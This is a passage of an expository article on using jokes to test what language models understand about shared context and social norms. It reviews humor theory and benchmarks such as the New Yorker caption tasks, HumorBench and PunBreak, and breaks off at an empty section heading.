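# Humor as a test of what AI systems know about shared context and social norms

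## What a joke requires of its listener

Getting a joke takes more than knowing the words. A listener has to fill in facts that the teller left out, work out what the people in the joke think they are doing, and notice which norm they break and how much the breach matters. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) therefore use jokes to test what a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more of it, has learned about people and their social norms.

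The field started with puns. JAPE, a program that Kim Binsted and Graeme Ritchie described in 1994, built riddles such as "What do you call a strange market? A bizarre bazaar" from a general, non-humorous lexicon. *Who's Laughing Now?*, a survey by Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), found that puns have dominated the field ever since and that there is still little work on producing or explaining other kinds of humor.

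### Shared knowledge and other minds

*Common ground* is the knowledge and assumptions that speaker and listener share and know they share. *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example that shows why sharing the knowledge isn't enough. Betty emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men now know about her visit, but neither knows that the other does. If she instead sends one email to both, her visit becomes common ground between them, and Fred can joke about it to Barney without explaining himself.

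People could keep track of which facts they share by relying on a single event that establishes a fact as shared, an account that the psychologist Herbert Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, takes from the philosopher David Lewis. The joint email shows each man the news and also shows him that the other has seen it. This account is more plausible than one in which people must track that each knows the fact, that each knows that each knows it, and so on. Clark counts 30 such propositions for two people after only four rounds, and nobody checks these before speaking.

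Clark separates personal common ground, which comes from shared experience, from communal common ground, which comes from belonging to the same group, such as dentists or French Canadians. Private jokes draw on the personal kind, but a joke in print has to rely on the communal kind, and its writer has to guess what readers know. *Developing the Incongruity-Resolution Theory* (Ritchie, 1999) cites a British sports journalist's line from the 1970s, "Kevin Keegan isn't fit to lace George Best's drinks." To get the joke, the reader needs to know that Best was a brilliant footballer with a severe alcohol problem, that Keegan was a famous but less gifted one, and that football people say a poor player isn't fit to lace a better one's boots.

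Clark doubts that chatbots can share much common ground with anyone, since they have no biography and belong to no community beyond "English speakers". This doubt is more about whether knowledge is shared than whether the chatbot has it. A language model may well have absorbed everything about George Best's drinking, but its user may still have no idea whether the model would recognize an allusion to it.

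*Theory of mind* is the ability to work out what someone else believes, wants or intends. In the classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket when she returns understands that a person can act on a false belief. Theater audiences have to keep track of several characters' beliefs at once. Clark points out that when Hamlet stabs through a wall hanging and kills Polonius, the audience has to remember that Gertrude knew who was hiding there, that Hamlet did not, and that Gertrude knew he did not.

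### What makes something funny

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2,500 years of discussion have produced little consensus on what humor is, though the rival theories may describe different aspects of humor. Hobbes tied laughter to a sudden feeling of superiority, while Spencer and Freud tied it to the release of nervous energy. The dominant view today, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Humor*, starts from incongruity, a clash with what we expect.

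In *incongruity and resolution*, the version of the theory that matters most for AI research, a joke sets up one reading, breaks it, and supplies a second reading that makes sense of the break. Ritchie shows that this theory has two forms. In one, the punchline brings out a hidden second meaning in the set-up. Mae West's line "Marriage is a great institution, but I'm not ready for an institution" does this by using "institution" the second time to mean a place where people are confined. In the other form, which the psychologist Jerry Suls proposed in 1972, the listener has to find a rule by which the punchline follows from the set-up. In Suls's example, O'Riley is on trial for armed robbery, hears the jury acquit him, and asks whether he can keep the money. No word has two meanings, but the listener has to reason that only the robber would have the money, so the question amounts to a confession.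 Suls also thought that the audience predicts a particular next line, such as O'Riley asking whether he may go. Ritchie found no evidence for that, and the joke doesn't seem to depend on it.

Incongruity alone can't explain humor, because a broken expectation may just as well frighten or disgust. McGraw and Warren (2010) point out that unintentionally killing a loved one would be incongruous, assert superiority and release aggressive tension, but is unlikely to be funny. They proposed that people laugh at a *benign violation*, something that breaks a norm yet seems harmless to the listener. Tickling is the simplest case, a mock attack by someone you trust. On their account, a violation can seem benign because another norm permits it, because the listener cares little about the broken norm, or because the violation feels far away.

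In one of five small experiments testing this, students read about a church that raffled off a Hummer SUV to attract members. Similar shares of churchgoers and non-churchgoers were disgusted (65 and 69 percent), but 92 percent of the non-churchgoers were amused, compared with 62 percent of the churchgoers. Only 39 people read the church version, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern is still informative because both groups recognized the same breach but differed in how much it amused them.

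A literal reader also misunderstands sarcasm and satire. *Sarcasm* is saying something whose literal meaning differs from, and is often opposite to, what the speaker means, usually to criticize. If a guest at a picnic in the hail says "Lovely day for it," a literal listener hears praise. Understanding the remark requires some idea of what the guest actually thinks, and psychologists have measured how closely understanding irony is related to theory of mind. *Satire* imitates or exaggerates a person, institution or view to criticize it. A mock news item in which a town council grants heritage status to its oldest pothole satirizes road repairs, but read literally it is false news.

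### The two hunters

From September 2001 to October 2002, the psychologist Richard Wiseman of the University of Hertfordshire ran LaughLab, a website where people submitted jokes and rated other people's. Guinness World Records' *Largest internet joke vote* counts more than 40,000 jokes and around two million votes. The winning joke pleased 65 percent of its audience, according to Chortle's *World's best joke revealed* (2002). It goes roughly like this:

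Two men are out hunting. One drops to the ground, eyes glazed, and seems to have stopped breathing. The other calls emergency services, says his friend is dead and asks what to do. The operator says, "Stay calm. First, let's make sure he's dead." There is a silence, and then a shot. The hunter comes back on the line and says, "OK, now what?"

The listener has to supply much of this. No gun is mentioned until one goes off, so the listener has to infer it from the word "hunting". The listener also knows that emergency operators try to keep people alive, can't see the patient, and don't take a frightened caller's word that someone has died. So when the operator proposes to make sure, the listener assumes the operator means feeling for a pulse or watching the chest. The listener makes this assumption so quickly that they don't notice the phrase's other meaning.

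The gunshot rules out the obvious reading of "Make sure he's dead", which is to check for a pulse, so the listener has to find another. The phrase can also mean "see to it that he is". This double meaning explains the words but not why the hunter fired. To understand that, the listener has to credit him with a false belief about what the operator wanted, much as the child credits Sally with a false belief about the marble. The last line, "OK, now what?", confirms this. A man who wanted his friend dead would hardly ask for further instructions, but the question makes sense from someone who believes he has carried out the first step and takes his understanding of that step to be common ground with the operator.

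The hunter has broken about the gravest norm there is, along with a lesser one, that people should interpret an instruction in light of its purpose. The death does not spoil the joke because the listener is kept at a distance from it, even though the plot is very close to McGraw and Warren's own example of something that is not funny. The hunters have no names or families, and the stock opening makes it clear at once that this is a story. The survivor means no harm and thinks he is doing as the operator asked, which partly excuses him. His friend may also have been dead already, in which case the shot killed nobody. If the victim had a name and a daughter, or the listener had lost a brother in a hunting accident, the violation might stop being benign, although the double meaning would be the same.

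In Chortle's report, Wiseman explained the joke using three of the old theories: it lets people feel superior to the hunter, eases an anxious situation, and surprises them with an incongruity. He has since called it the joke that most people didn't hate, an average of many tastes. Radiolab (2010) called the results "extremely skewed" because they cover only people willing and able to fill out joke surveys on the internet.

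### Five abilities

A person who handles the hunters joke well, as listener and then as teller, does at least five things, and researchers can test an AI system on each of them separately:

1. noticing that something is a joke;
2. recovering its point;
3. predicting who will find it funny;
4. judging whether it is acceptable in this setting;
5. signaling when one is joking oneself.

There are reasons to think a listener can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others, so a good score on one may not predict the rest.

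*Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) defines humor detection as deciding automatically whether a text is intended to be humorous. A program might recognize the hunters joke from its form alone, without understanding what the operator meant, because jokes often have features like two unnamed men, a short scene and a curt last line in quotation marks. Loakman and colleagues therefore regard detection scores as open to statistical flukes, but consider it vanishingly unlikely that a system would produce a coherent explanation by accident. According to *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (2025), explaining a standalone pun usually requires only finding the word and its other meaning, whereas explaining more complex jokes requires common sense, an understanding of social constructs and esoteric knowledge.

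Even if a model's correct explanation of the hunters joke is not an accident, the model may be repeating what it has read. The joke has been in print for decades (Wiseman traced it to the comedian Spike Milligan, as The Independent reported), often with an analysis attached, so new jokes make a better test.

Even a sound explanation can contain mistakes, and graders have to decide which ones count. The rubric in *Re-defining Humor Data Objects for AI Humor Research* (2026) separately assesses whether an explanation finds the true mechanism and whether it brings in unsupported facts. Human experts can find the mechanism and still get the facts wrong. Discover Magazine's *Is your funniest joke falling flat?* quotes a psychology paper that correctly traces the humor of the hunters joke to the two meanings of "make sure he's dead", but has the surviving hunter "firing again", with a "second shot",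 when the joke contains only one.

Predicting who will laugh at a joke takes knowledge of audiences, so someone could explain a joke perfectly and still misjudge who will find it funny. Chortle reported that LaughLab's raters in Britain, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand preferred wordplay, while Americans and Canadians preferred jokes at someone's expense. To test such predictions, researchers need records of what real audiences preferred, such as the votes in The New Yorker's cartoon caption contest.

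Something can be funny without being acceptable. In another of McGraw and Warren's experiments, 66 people on a university campus read short scenarios and reported whether the behavior was wrong and whether they had laughed. In one scenario, the mother of the bride pocketed the staff's tips at a wedding; 94 percent called this wrong and 32 percent laughed. In another, a sausage company hired a rabbi to promote its pork; 21 percent called this wrong and 62 percent laughed. A system that learned only what makes people laugh would be poor at predicting what they approve of. Whether a joke is acceptable also depends on the setting. The hunters joke is fine at most dinner tables but would be cruel as a reply to someone who has just typed that a friend has collapsed.

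When the system tells a joke, it has to signal that it isn't making a sincere assertion. A *sincere assertion* is a statement the speaker puts forward as true, as opposed to one made in a joke, a role or a game. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker distinguishes believing something from merely accepting it, which means treating it as true for the purposes of the conversation. Someone listening to a joke only has to accept what is said, and the joke goes wrong if the listener doesn't know that. Similarly, McGraw and Warren note that play fighting is unlikely to get a laugh if the attacker seems serious or the other person doesn't trust him. A chatbot that recognizes all its users' irony could still fail to signal its own, for example by making a deadpan remark in the tone it uses for medical advice.

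Testers also need to sort wrong answers by cause. A model that misses the line about George Best's drinks may simply lack the facts, and a tester can find out by supplying them and asking again. A model that misses the hunters joke probably has the facts about what operators and rifles do but fails to connect them, so supplying more facts would not help. Asking it what the hunter thought the operator wanted would reveal that failure. If a model explains the joke correctly but gives it a low score for funniness, it has made no correctable error, since about a third of the audience didn't care for the winning joke either. The score can be wrong only as a prediction about a particular group, so the tester has to specify the group before asking.

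## Tests that ask models to explain jokes

A tester can check whether a model understands a joke by asking it to explain the joke. The answers are hard to mark because two correct explanations may share hardly any words. Many researchers therefore use multiple-choice questions, which a computer can mark but which a model can sometimes answer without understanding the joke. The New Yorker's cartoon caption contest has supplied material for both kinds of test.

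### The New Yorker caption contest

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) builds three tasks from 14 years of *The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest, in which readers submit captions for a cartoon, editors pick three finalists, and readers vote for the winner. In the matching task, a model gets a cartoon and five captions and has to pick the one written for that cartoon. The other four were finalists in other weeks, so each is a good joke about a different cartoon. In the ranking task, the model predicts which of two captions people preferred, which is largely a question of taste. In the explanation task, it has to explain why a caption is funny.

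Even matching a caption to its cartoon can take several steps of inference. One cartoon contains absurdly large mugs, and its winning caption is "Can you please pass the cow?" The reader has to notice the size of the mugs, work out how much milk they would need, and infer that this would take a whole cow.

Image models were weak at the time, so Hessel and colleagues ran the tasks both on the cartoons themselves and on descriptions written by people. The best model working from images, a version of OpenAI's CLIP with extra training on the contest, matched 62 percent of the captions correctly, compared with 94 percent for people. The human figure comes from only three people, two of whom co-wrote the paper. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reached 84.5 percent from the descriptions. As a control, a model given the five captions but no cartoon scored 19.4 percent, about what guessing would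 give, so the wording of the captions did not give the answer away.

For the explanation task, one of the researchers wrote 651 explanations, as if to a friend who didn't get the joke. Paid judges then saw two explanations at a time and picked the better one, a method called *pairwise comparison*. They preferred the human explanation to GPT-4's in 68 percent of cases (50 percent would be a tie). They preferred GPT-4's to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, in 93 percent, so the gap between models and humans was closing fast.

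When all three judges sided with the human, GPT-4 had usually misread the scene. In one cartoon, two cavepeople in a hole look at a caveman in a cave, and the caption is "Personally, I'm not a big fan of modern architecture." GPT-4 took the hole to be the modern architecture, but the caption refers to the cave. In eight cases all three judges sided with GPT-4, and in five of those both explanations gave the same idea in different styles. Such preferences therefore measure style as well as understanding.

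*Computational Humor with Multimodal LLMs* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the matching task with newer models that read images directly. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 82.3 percent, which narrowed the gap with people from about 32 points to 12. The best model with freely downloadable weights scored 61.8 percent. Some of the lower scores look unreliable. On a simpler task in the same comparison, counting the characters in a manga panel, the large model InternVL3.5-38B was right 13 percent of the time, while a much smaller model from the same family was right 91 percent of the time. A fault in how the large model's answers were read seems more likely than an inability to count. Liang and colleagues did not test the strongest commercial models of 2026, so 82.3 percent does not show how well the best current models perform.

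### HumorBench

In *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025) set out to grade explanations for content alone. Their test, HumorBench, contains about 300 captioned cartoons from the contest and from the archive Cartoonstock. The model reads the caption and a neutral description of the cartoon, then explains the joke in fewer than 200 words. Each cartoon has one to three "elements", short statements of points that any correct explanation must mention. An *LLM judge*, a language model used to grade other models' output, receives the description, the caption, the explanation and one element, and returns a pass or a fail. A model's score is the share of elements that its explanations cover.

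The researchers began with 655 elements. To remove vague ones, they had two models write sample explanations and ran the judge ten times on each. If its verdicts on an element disagreed more than 30 percent of the time, they rewrote or dropped the element. They repeated this until fewer than 5 percent of the elements were problematic, which left 499. A former chief cartoon editor of The New Yorker reviewed 30 of them and found them fair. The filtering makes the grading consistent, but it may also have removed some of the subtler points, since a judge's verdicts are most likely to vary on those.

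GPT-4o graded the explanations. It agreed with human experts 92 percent of the time on the 300 explanations they also graded, and it didn't noticeably favor its own explanations.

OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering, scored highest at 87.5 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 all scored about 80 percent. On the 100 elements that models missed most often, which Narad and colleagues call the hard subset, o3 scored about 60 percent, Claude 54 percent and GPT-4o 43 percent. These low scores are partly a result of how the subset was chosen, since it was selected using the same group of models' mistakes.

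The judge passed 14.8 percent of the explanations that the experts had failed, and failed 6.5 percent of those that they had passed. At these rates, the mistakes cancel out when 69 percent of a model's answers are right. Above that point the judge's score is too low, because most of the answers are good and the judge has few bad ones to pass by mistake. Narad and colleagues call the judge's errors a leniency bias and advise treating every score as an upper bound, but that advice is wrong for the strongest models. If the same rates hold for o3, its 87.5 percent corresponds to roughly 92 percent by human grading, and its 60 percent on the hard subset to about 57 percent.

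Narad and colleagues remark that several of the hard items are easy for people, but they report no scores for human-written explanations on the same rubric. Someone writing within a 200-word limit would surely leave out some elements too, and might not reach 87.5 percent. People scored 94 percent on matching, but that doesn't show how they would do here, because picking a caption is a different task from covering every point on a list.

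The test also has no published scores for 2026 models. Narad and colleagues' leaderboard shows results as of July 2025. Newer models generally beat older ones from the same company, so the best current systems would probably do better than o3.

### A weasel and two sharks

In one HumorBench cartoon, a man in a suit with an American-flag pin speaks from a podium in a forest clearing. Aides stand behind him, and a deer, a snake, a frog and some birds look on. The caption is "As a weasel, I need your vote." The explanation has to cover two elements, that people insult politicians by calling them weasels and that the word means both the animal and a devious person. A model would cover both by answering that the candidate is addressing animals as one of their own while using the word that people use for dishonest politicians.

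Suppose instead that a model explains that the candidate is posing as an animal to win animal votes, much as candidates put on hard hats to visit factories. This explanation would fail on both elements because it leaves out the insult. Without the insult, the reader can't see what is wrong with the line, which is that a politician is cheerfully admitting to what his opponents accuse him of. The explanation is still a sensible account of the scene, and it arguably captures part of the joke, since "As a mother, I..." is a stock opening in campaign speeches.

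The shark cartoon has only one element, and six in ten models missed it. Two sharks face each other in the sea. One is carrying a person on its back, with only the person's lower half visible, and says to the other, "How about some help carrying the groceries?" The element is that the person is the groceries. To understand this, the reader has to take the sharks' point of view, in which a swimmer is food that somebody has to bring home. A model that misses this may still describe the sharks as bickering like a couple over household chores, which is correct but incomplete.

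It is hard to tell whether such a model has missed the point or just left it unsaid. The judge passes only explanations that cover the element explicitly, and a person explaining this cartoon might not bother to add that sharks eat people. The same problem arises with a cartoon in which a bald man sits contentedly on a giant egg, and one of two women drinking tea nearby says she doesn't know how to tell him that it isn't his. The required element is that he should already know, because humans don't lay eggs. Only 27 percent of the models mentioned this, though the others almost certainly knew that humans don't lay eggs. A follow-up question, such as "What are the groceries?" for the shark cartoon, would show whether a model had understood the point it left out.

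Other failures look more like real misunderstandings. In one joke, set in a workshop full of elves with laptops, a distressed elf says of a message, "It's from Santa, and it goes way, way beyond jolly." No model explained that Santa, as the boss, had made an inappropriate advance to an employee. The reader has to infer this from the euphemism, the elf's upset face and some knowledge of office norms.

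Narad and colleagues found no type of humor that accounted for the hard items. Wordplay made up 24 percent of all elements and 19 percent of the hard ones. Cultural references made up 19 and 18 percent, and toxic or shocking material 26 and 27 percent. The hard items may instead share a large number of unstated steps between the caption and its point.

### Does practice at mathematics help?

Narad and colleagues report that models that do well on science and puzzle tests also tend to do well on HumorBench. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. HumorBench's correlation with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, was 0.74. Its correlation with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule, was 0.65. The ARC-AGI figure rose to 0.94 when they left out OpenAI's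 o-series models because those models had special training for the puzzles.

These correlations are based on very few models. The published significance levels imply nine models for the science questions and six for the highest correlation, 0.94, which means that the two rankings of those six differ only in the order of one neighboring pair. Newer and larger models also tend to be better at most things, so they would rank higher on both lists even if solving puzzles and understanding jokes had little in common.

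Comparing a model before and after training gives better evidence. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by further training its general model V3, through trial and error, on mathematical and scientific problems only. On the hard subset, V3 scored 39.6 percent and R1-Zero scored 51.2 percent. The full R1, whose training also included other material such as reading comprehension, scored the same as R1-Zero. Microsoft's Phi-4 Reasoning Plus, which was trained on mathematics and code, also outscored the model it was built from. This training can't have taught either model about Santa or office life. It may have taught them to look for another reading when the first doesn't account for every word, as a person does when working out a difficult caption.

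Part of the gain may simply come from models writing out several readings of a caption, which gives them more chances to mention the right one. R1-Zero and Phi-4 Reasoning Plus include their working in their answers, and the judge saw up to the last 1,000 tokens (word fragments) of it, although the instructions called for fewer than 200 words. The judge was also told not to penalize extra material.

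More thinking does not always help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet improved from 80.4 to 83.6 percent with a small allowance for thinking, then got worse as the allowance grew. Liang and colleagues compared two versions of a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, one of which reasons at length. The reasoning version was better at detecting dark humor (66 versus 49 percent) but worse at matching New Yorker captions (46 versus 51 percent) and at filling in missing words in memes (38 versus 50 percent).

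### Reddit jokes and silent film

New Yorker cartoons are a narrow sample of humor, as Hessel and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers have since built tests for Arabic and Chinese jokes, and others have varied the type of joke in English. *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, by Loakman, Thorne and Lin, uses 600 jokes, 150 of each of four types. Homographic puns use one word in two senses. Heterographic puns use one word to suggest another that sounds like it, as when someone who has swallowed food coloring feels they have "dyed" a little inside. The other two types are popular Reddit jokes that need only general knowledge and popular Reddit jokes that refer to particular people or events.

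Eight models from 2024 and early 2025 explained every joke in about 100 words. One of the researchers graded all 4,800 explanations from 0 to 5, once for accuracy and once for completeness, and counted an explanation as good if it scored at least 4 on both. Two students regraded 320 of them and about 80 percent of the time agreed with the researcher on whether the explanation was good. The models generally scored higher on accuracy than on completeness, so they omitted details more often than they invented them.

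No model explained all types of joke reliably. Homographic puns were the easiest, followed by heterographic puns, general Reddit jokes and topical Reddit jokes. Performance fell much more between puns and Reddit jokes than between general and topical Reddit jokes. In a regression where a negative coefficient means a lower chance of a good explanation, the two Reddit groups had coefficients of −0.51 and −0.57. Studies that test only puns therefore overestimate how well models explain jokes, even jokes that require no special knowledge.

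Topical knowledge mattered most for small models. One joke was about a new "teenage snack food market" that had earned the makers of Tide laundry detergent enough to advertise at the Super Bowl. It refers to the Tide Pod Challenge of 2018, in which teenagers dared each other to eat capsules of detergent. The full-size versions of GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 recognized the reference, but their smaller versions missed it. GPT-4o Mini suggested that sales had risen because "teenagers are known for being messy eaters". This explanation fits the words of the joke and would convince a reader who hadn't heard of the challenge.

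Reasoning models did poorly here, which appears to conflict with HumorBench's results. DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning model beat few of the non-reasoning models, and its 8-billion-parameter one came last. However, both were smaller Llama models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate the original R1, not R1 itself. The grading also differed, since Loakman and colleagues took off points for false statements while HumorBench's judge ignored extra material. If long reasoning produces both more correct claims and more invented ones, it will raise scores under HumorBench's rules but may lower them under Loakman and colleagues' rules.

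*v-Hub* (Shi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 1,218 funny clips that don't depend on speech. Of these, 267 come from Charlie Chaplin's silent films and the rest from the internet, and they last 14 seconds on average. Models had to match captions to clips, explain what was funny, and answer ordinary questions about what happened. They received either a detailed written description, the video alone, or the video with its sound.

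Most models did better with the description than with the video. On caption matching, the open model Qwen2.5-VL was right 72.6 percent of the time from text and 66.6 percent from video. A smaller model, MiniCPM2.6-o, rose from 36.2 to 44.2 percent when it was also given the music and sound effects, but it scored 53.1 percent from text. Part of the difficulty is therefore seeing what happens in the video, which is separate from understanding the humor. The description also contains some interpretation, because its writer had to decide which details were needed to understand the humor and include them all.

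The matching task in v-Hub may have a weakness that Hessel and colleagues avoided. The correct caption is always a "creative" one that adds something to the clip, while the four wrong ones are plain descriptions of other clips, so a model might pick the creative caption as the odd one out without watching the clip. Running the task with the captions alone, as Hessel and colleagues did for the cartoons, would show how much this affects scores.

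### Puns with the pun taken out

A model that explains a real joke correctly may still be responding partly to its form. *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023) found that the chatbot could explain puns that fit a pattern it had learned but failed on other kinds. One way to test for this is to change a joke so that it keeps its form but is no longer funny.

In *Pun Unintended*, Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025) identified six stock patterns, such as the one in "Old bankers never die, they just lose interest," in a widely used collection of puns and ordinary sentences. Of the 173 test sentences containing one of these patterns, 171 were puns, so a program that looked only for the pattern would almost always be right. They then built a set of 1,200 sentences in which each pattern occurred equally often with and without a pun. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke"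 stops being a pun when "a joke" is replaced with "chaotic."

The test covered seven models. Among the sentences the models labeled as puns, the share that were puns fell by 16 to 23 percentage points on the new set. DeepSeek R1 identified 98 percent of the real puns, but about three in ten of the sentences it labeled as puns were not. Asking models to name the two words behind each pun made them label sentences more carefully, so testers have a practical reason to ask for explanations even when they only need a yes or no.

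Zangari and Marcuzzo built a harsher test, PunBreak, by taking 200 puns and replacing the word that carried the double meaning. For example, "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon" plays on "drag on". They replaced "dragon" with a near-synonym ("wyvern"), a synonym of the hidden phrase ("prolong"), a nonsense phrase that sounds similar ("brag gone"), or a random word ("tick"). A model that understood the original should see that the version with "prolong" is just a plain statement about fairy tales.

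GPT-4o, the best of the seven models overall, correctly rejected 59 percent of the ruined puns that used a synonym of the hidden meaning, but only 33 percent of those that used a sound-alike. Random guessing would have given 50 percent. The models correctly rejected at least 80 percent of a control group of random sentences, so they weren't simply calling everything a pun, and the problem was specific to the ruined puns. Zangari and Marcuzzo suspect that the models were restoring the original puns.

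Some of the failures are more excusable than others. A reader who hears "drag on" in "brag gone" may reasonably call it a bad pun, and someone who thinks of a dragon when they read "wyvern" has recovered the original joke. Zangari and Marcuzzo say that language experts had not fully checked their labels and that some accidental puns may remain. Errors on the sentences with "prolong" and "tick" are harder to excuse this way, and GPT-4o got at least four in ten of the "prolong" type wrong.

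Five native English speakers examined the explanations that accompanied 80 wrong answers from each of three models. The most common fault, found in 66 of GPT-4o's 80 answers, was claiming a second meaning that nothing in the sentence supported. The next most common was claiming that two words sound alike when they don't. After the researchers replaced "attention" with "ukulele" in one sentence, GPT-4o still found a pun by claiming a resemblance in sound that doesn't exist. Loakman and colleagues also saw models invent similarities of sound when explaining heterographic puns. Language models are trained mostly on written text, so they learn about pronunciation only indirectly. In *Phonetic Cues Improve LLM-Based Pun Detection in Short Text*, Thaniserikaran and Harikrishnan (2026) improved the detection of sound-based puns by using a pronouncing dictionary to compare words sound by sound.

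### Training on one kind of humor and testing on another

If a model learns what makes things funny, rather than what one kind of joke looks like, what it learns should carry over to other kinds. In *One Joke to Rule them All?*, Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf (2025) trained two small models from 2023, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, to tell funny texts from unfunny ones. They used four collections: joking questions customers asked about Amazon products, dad jokes from Reddit, one-liners, and satirical headlines from The Onion. Half of each collection was unfunny, so guessing would score 50 percent.

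Mistral did better than LLaMA-2 in most cases. Its accuracy, in percent, was as follows:

| Trained on | Amazon questions | Dad jokes | Headlines | One-liners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon questions | 91 | 62 | 75 | 72 |
| Dad jokes | 69 | 94 | 68 | 71 |
| Headlines | 65 | 56 | 97 | 62 |
| One-liners | 64 | 51 | 67 | 95 |

Mistral was right more than 90 percent of the time on the kind of humor it was trained on, and between 51 and 75 percent of the time on other kinds. Training on several kinds at once improved the average on unfamiliar humor by about 2 to 4 percentage points. Some learning therefore carries over to new kinds of humor, but most of what produced the high scores on familiar humor does not.

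Training on dad jokes helped the models with the other three kinds of humor, but training on those kinds helped little with dad jokes. Even after training on all three, both models scored only 55 to 57 percent on dad jokes. Turgeman and colleagues attribute this to the jokes' complexity, since many tell a short story and mix puns with irony and cultural references.

The way the researchers built the collections suggests another reason. The unfunny counterparts of the one-liners were news headlines, proverbs and sentences from a general collection of British English, which differ from jokes in many ways besides not being funny. Dad jokes had no existing unfunny counterparts, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite them without the humor while keeping the style and subject. "Why can't milk cartons walk? Because they lactose" became "Why can't milk containers move? They lack appendages."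 A model that has learned to separate one-liners from proverbs by their style can't use that skill on these pairs. Its score of 51 percent on dad jokes is what one would expect if it had learned mostly style. A model trained on the matched pairs has to rely on something closer to the joke itself, which would explain why dad jokes were such good training material.

This reading also has a weakness. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the unfunny versions, so a model could reach 94 percent on dad jokes by distinguishing machine-written text from Reddit posts. Both models are also small and old, and Turgeman and colleagues picked them partly because they started near chance. The experiment is better evidence of how easily training on jokes can go wrong than of what the best current models know.

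### Jokes the models have already read

Models may have been trained on other test jokes besides the hunters joke. Loakman and colleagues think the training data for their models probably included most of the 600 jokes. The Reddit posts dated from 2008 to 2019, well before the models' training ended. But they argue that explanations are much rarer online than jokes, since people who upvote a joke seldom need it explained, and a check of part of their collection supported this.

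This defense is weaker for New Yorker cartoons. Hessel and colleagues published their 651 explanations along with the captions, and HumorBench took some of its captions from the same public data. The training data of models built since then may therefore include a researcher's explanation of some of the jokes in HumorBench. Outsiders can't easily tell which models this affects, because developers rarely disclose what they train on.

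Zangari and Marcuzzo tried to avoid this problem by assembling 128 puns, some taken from websites, some remembered and some invented, and pairing each with a rewritten version that had no pun. They scored models by F1, a measure that combines the share of puns a model finds with how often it is right when it reports one. GPT-4o's best score fell from 93 on the older collection to 87 on the new one, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 91 to 79. Memorization of the older puns could explain part of the drop, but so could the closer resemblance between the new puns and their rewritten versions. RoBERTa, a much smaller model trained on the older collection, fell from 92.5 to 64, below the 67 that a program would have scored by calling every sentence in the new set a pun.

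Memorizing a pun can also lower a model's score. Someone who knows the line about fairy tales well may read "dragon" where the page has "wyvern". A model that has seen the original many times could make the same mistake, which may partly explain its failures on PunBreak. Zangari and Marcuzzo say they couldn't fully separate this effect from a bias toward the form of a pun. Since PunBreak mixes puns from the older collection with newly gathered ones, comparing results on the two groups would be a first step. A cleaner test would alter only puns that the researchers had written and never published.

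## Blind ratings of jokes written by models

A model can explain other people's jokes and still be unable to write one. To test whether it can, researchers ask people to rate how funny models' jokes are, often alongside human ones, without saying who wrote them. Hiding the author matters because people expect little of a machine's jokes and might rate them lower if they knew the source. If a rater laughs at a new joke, its writer has correctly guessed what a stranger knows, expects and will tolerate. A laugh at an old joke is much weaker evidence of that ability because someone else made the guess.

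Raters either score each joke on a scale or pick the better of two. Scores are hard to compare across raters because one person's 3 may be another's 5. Pairwise comparison avoids this problem, but one joke wins even when both are bad, so the votes don't show whether raters found either one funny.

### Old jokes and new ones

For *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, Sophie Jentzsch and Kristian Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times in early 2023, using ten wordings and starting a new conversation each time. Of the 1,008 jokes, more than 90 percent were the same 25. The most frequent, about a scarecrow who wins an award for being "outstanding in his field", came up 140 times, and the top four made up about half the total. All 25 were already on the internet. About half of the remaining jokes were variations on the 25, and some of these no longer made sense. In one, a man puts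 his money in a blender because he wants to make time fly. ChatGPT had apparently merged a joke about money in a freezer ("cold hard cash") with one about a watch in a blender.

ChatGPT had no record of telling the scarecrow joke before, and a person who met a thousand strangers might also tell them all the same few jokes. The repetition matters mainly for testing, because raters who enjoyed these jokes would be crediting whoever first wrote them. A fair test therefore needs prompts that have no ready-made answer.

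Gorenz and Schwarz (2024), in *How funny is ChatGPT?*, ran such a test on ChatGPT 3.5. They used prompts such as giving a new meaning to an acronym like "C.O.W.", naming a lesser-known room in the White House, or giving an honest and funny verdict on a friend's terrible singing. They had answers to nine prompts from 105 American online workers, after excluding 18 others who admitted to copying. ChatGPT wrote 20 answers to each prompt. Another 200 people then rated random samples of the human and ChatGPT answers from 0 to 6.

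ChatGPT's answers averaged 2.63 and the human answers 2.20. About 70 percent of raters scored ChatGPT's answers higher on average, and 27 percent scored the human answers higher. ChatGPT outscored 87 percent of the human writers on the insults, 73 percent on the acronyms and 63 percent on filling in blanks. Both averages were below the midpoint of the scale, though, so raters didn't find either set of answers very funny. The human writers were also ordinary people paid $2.58 for the session.

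Gorenz and Schwarz then compared ChatGPT with professional writers. They gave it 50 headlines from the "Local" section of The Onion and asked for 20 more in the same style. When 217 students rated a mixture of real and imitation headlines, ChatGPT's did at least as well as The Onion's. This is a stronger result than the one against online workers, but ChatGPT had a lot of help. The Onion's writers had already worked out the style and the kind of subject that suits it, and the 50 examples included the 20 Onion headlines that the students rated. The researchers also chose the local section because its jokes don't depend on recent news, which ChatGPT 3.5 didn't have.

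### Why models repeat themselves

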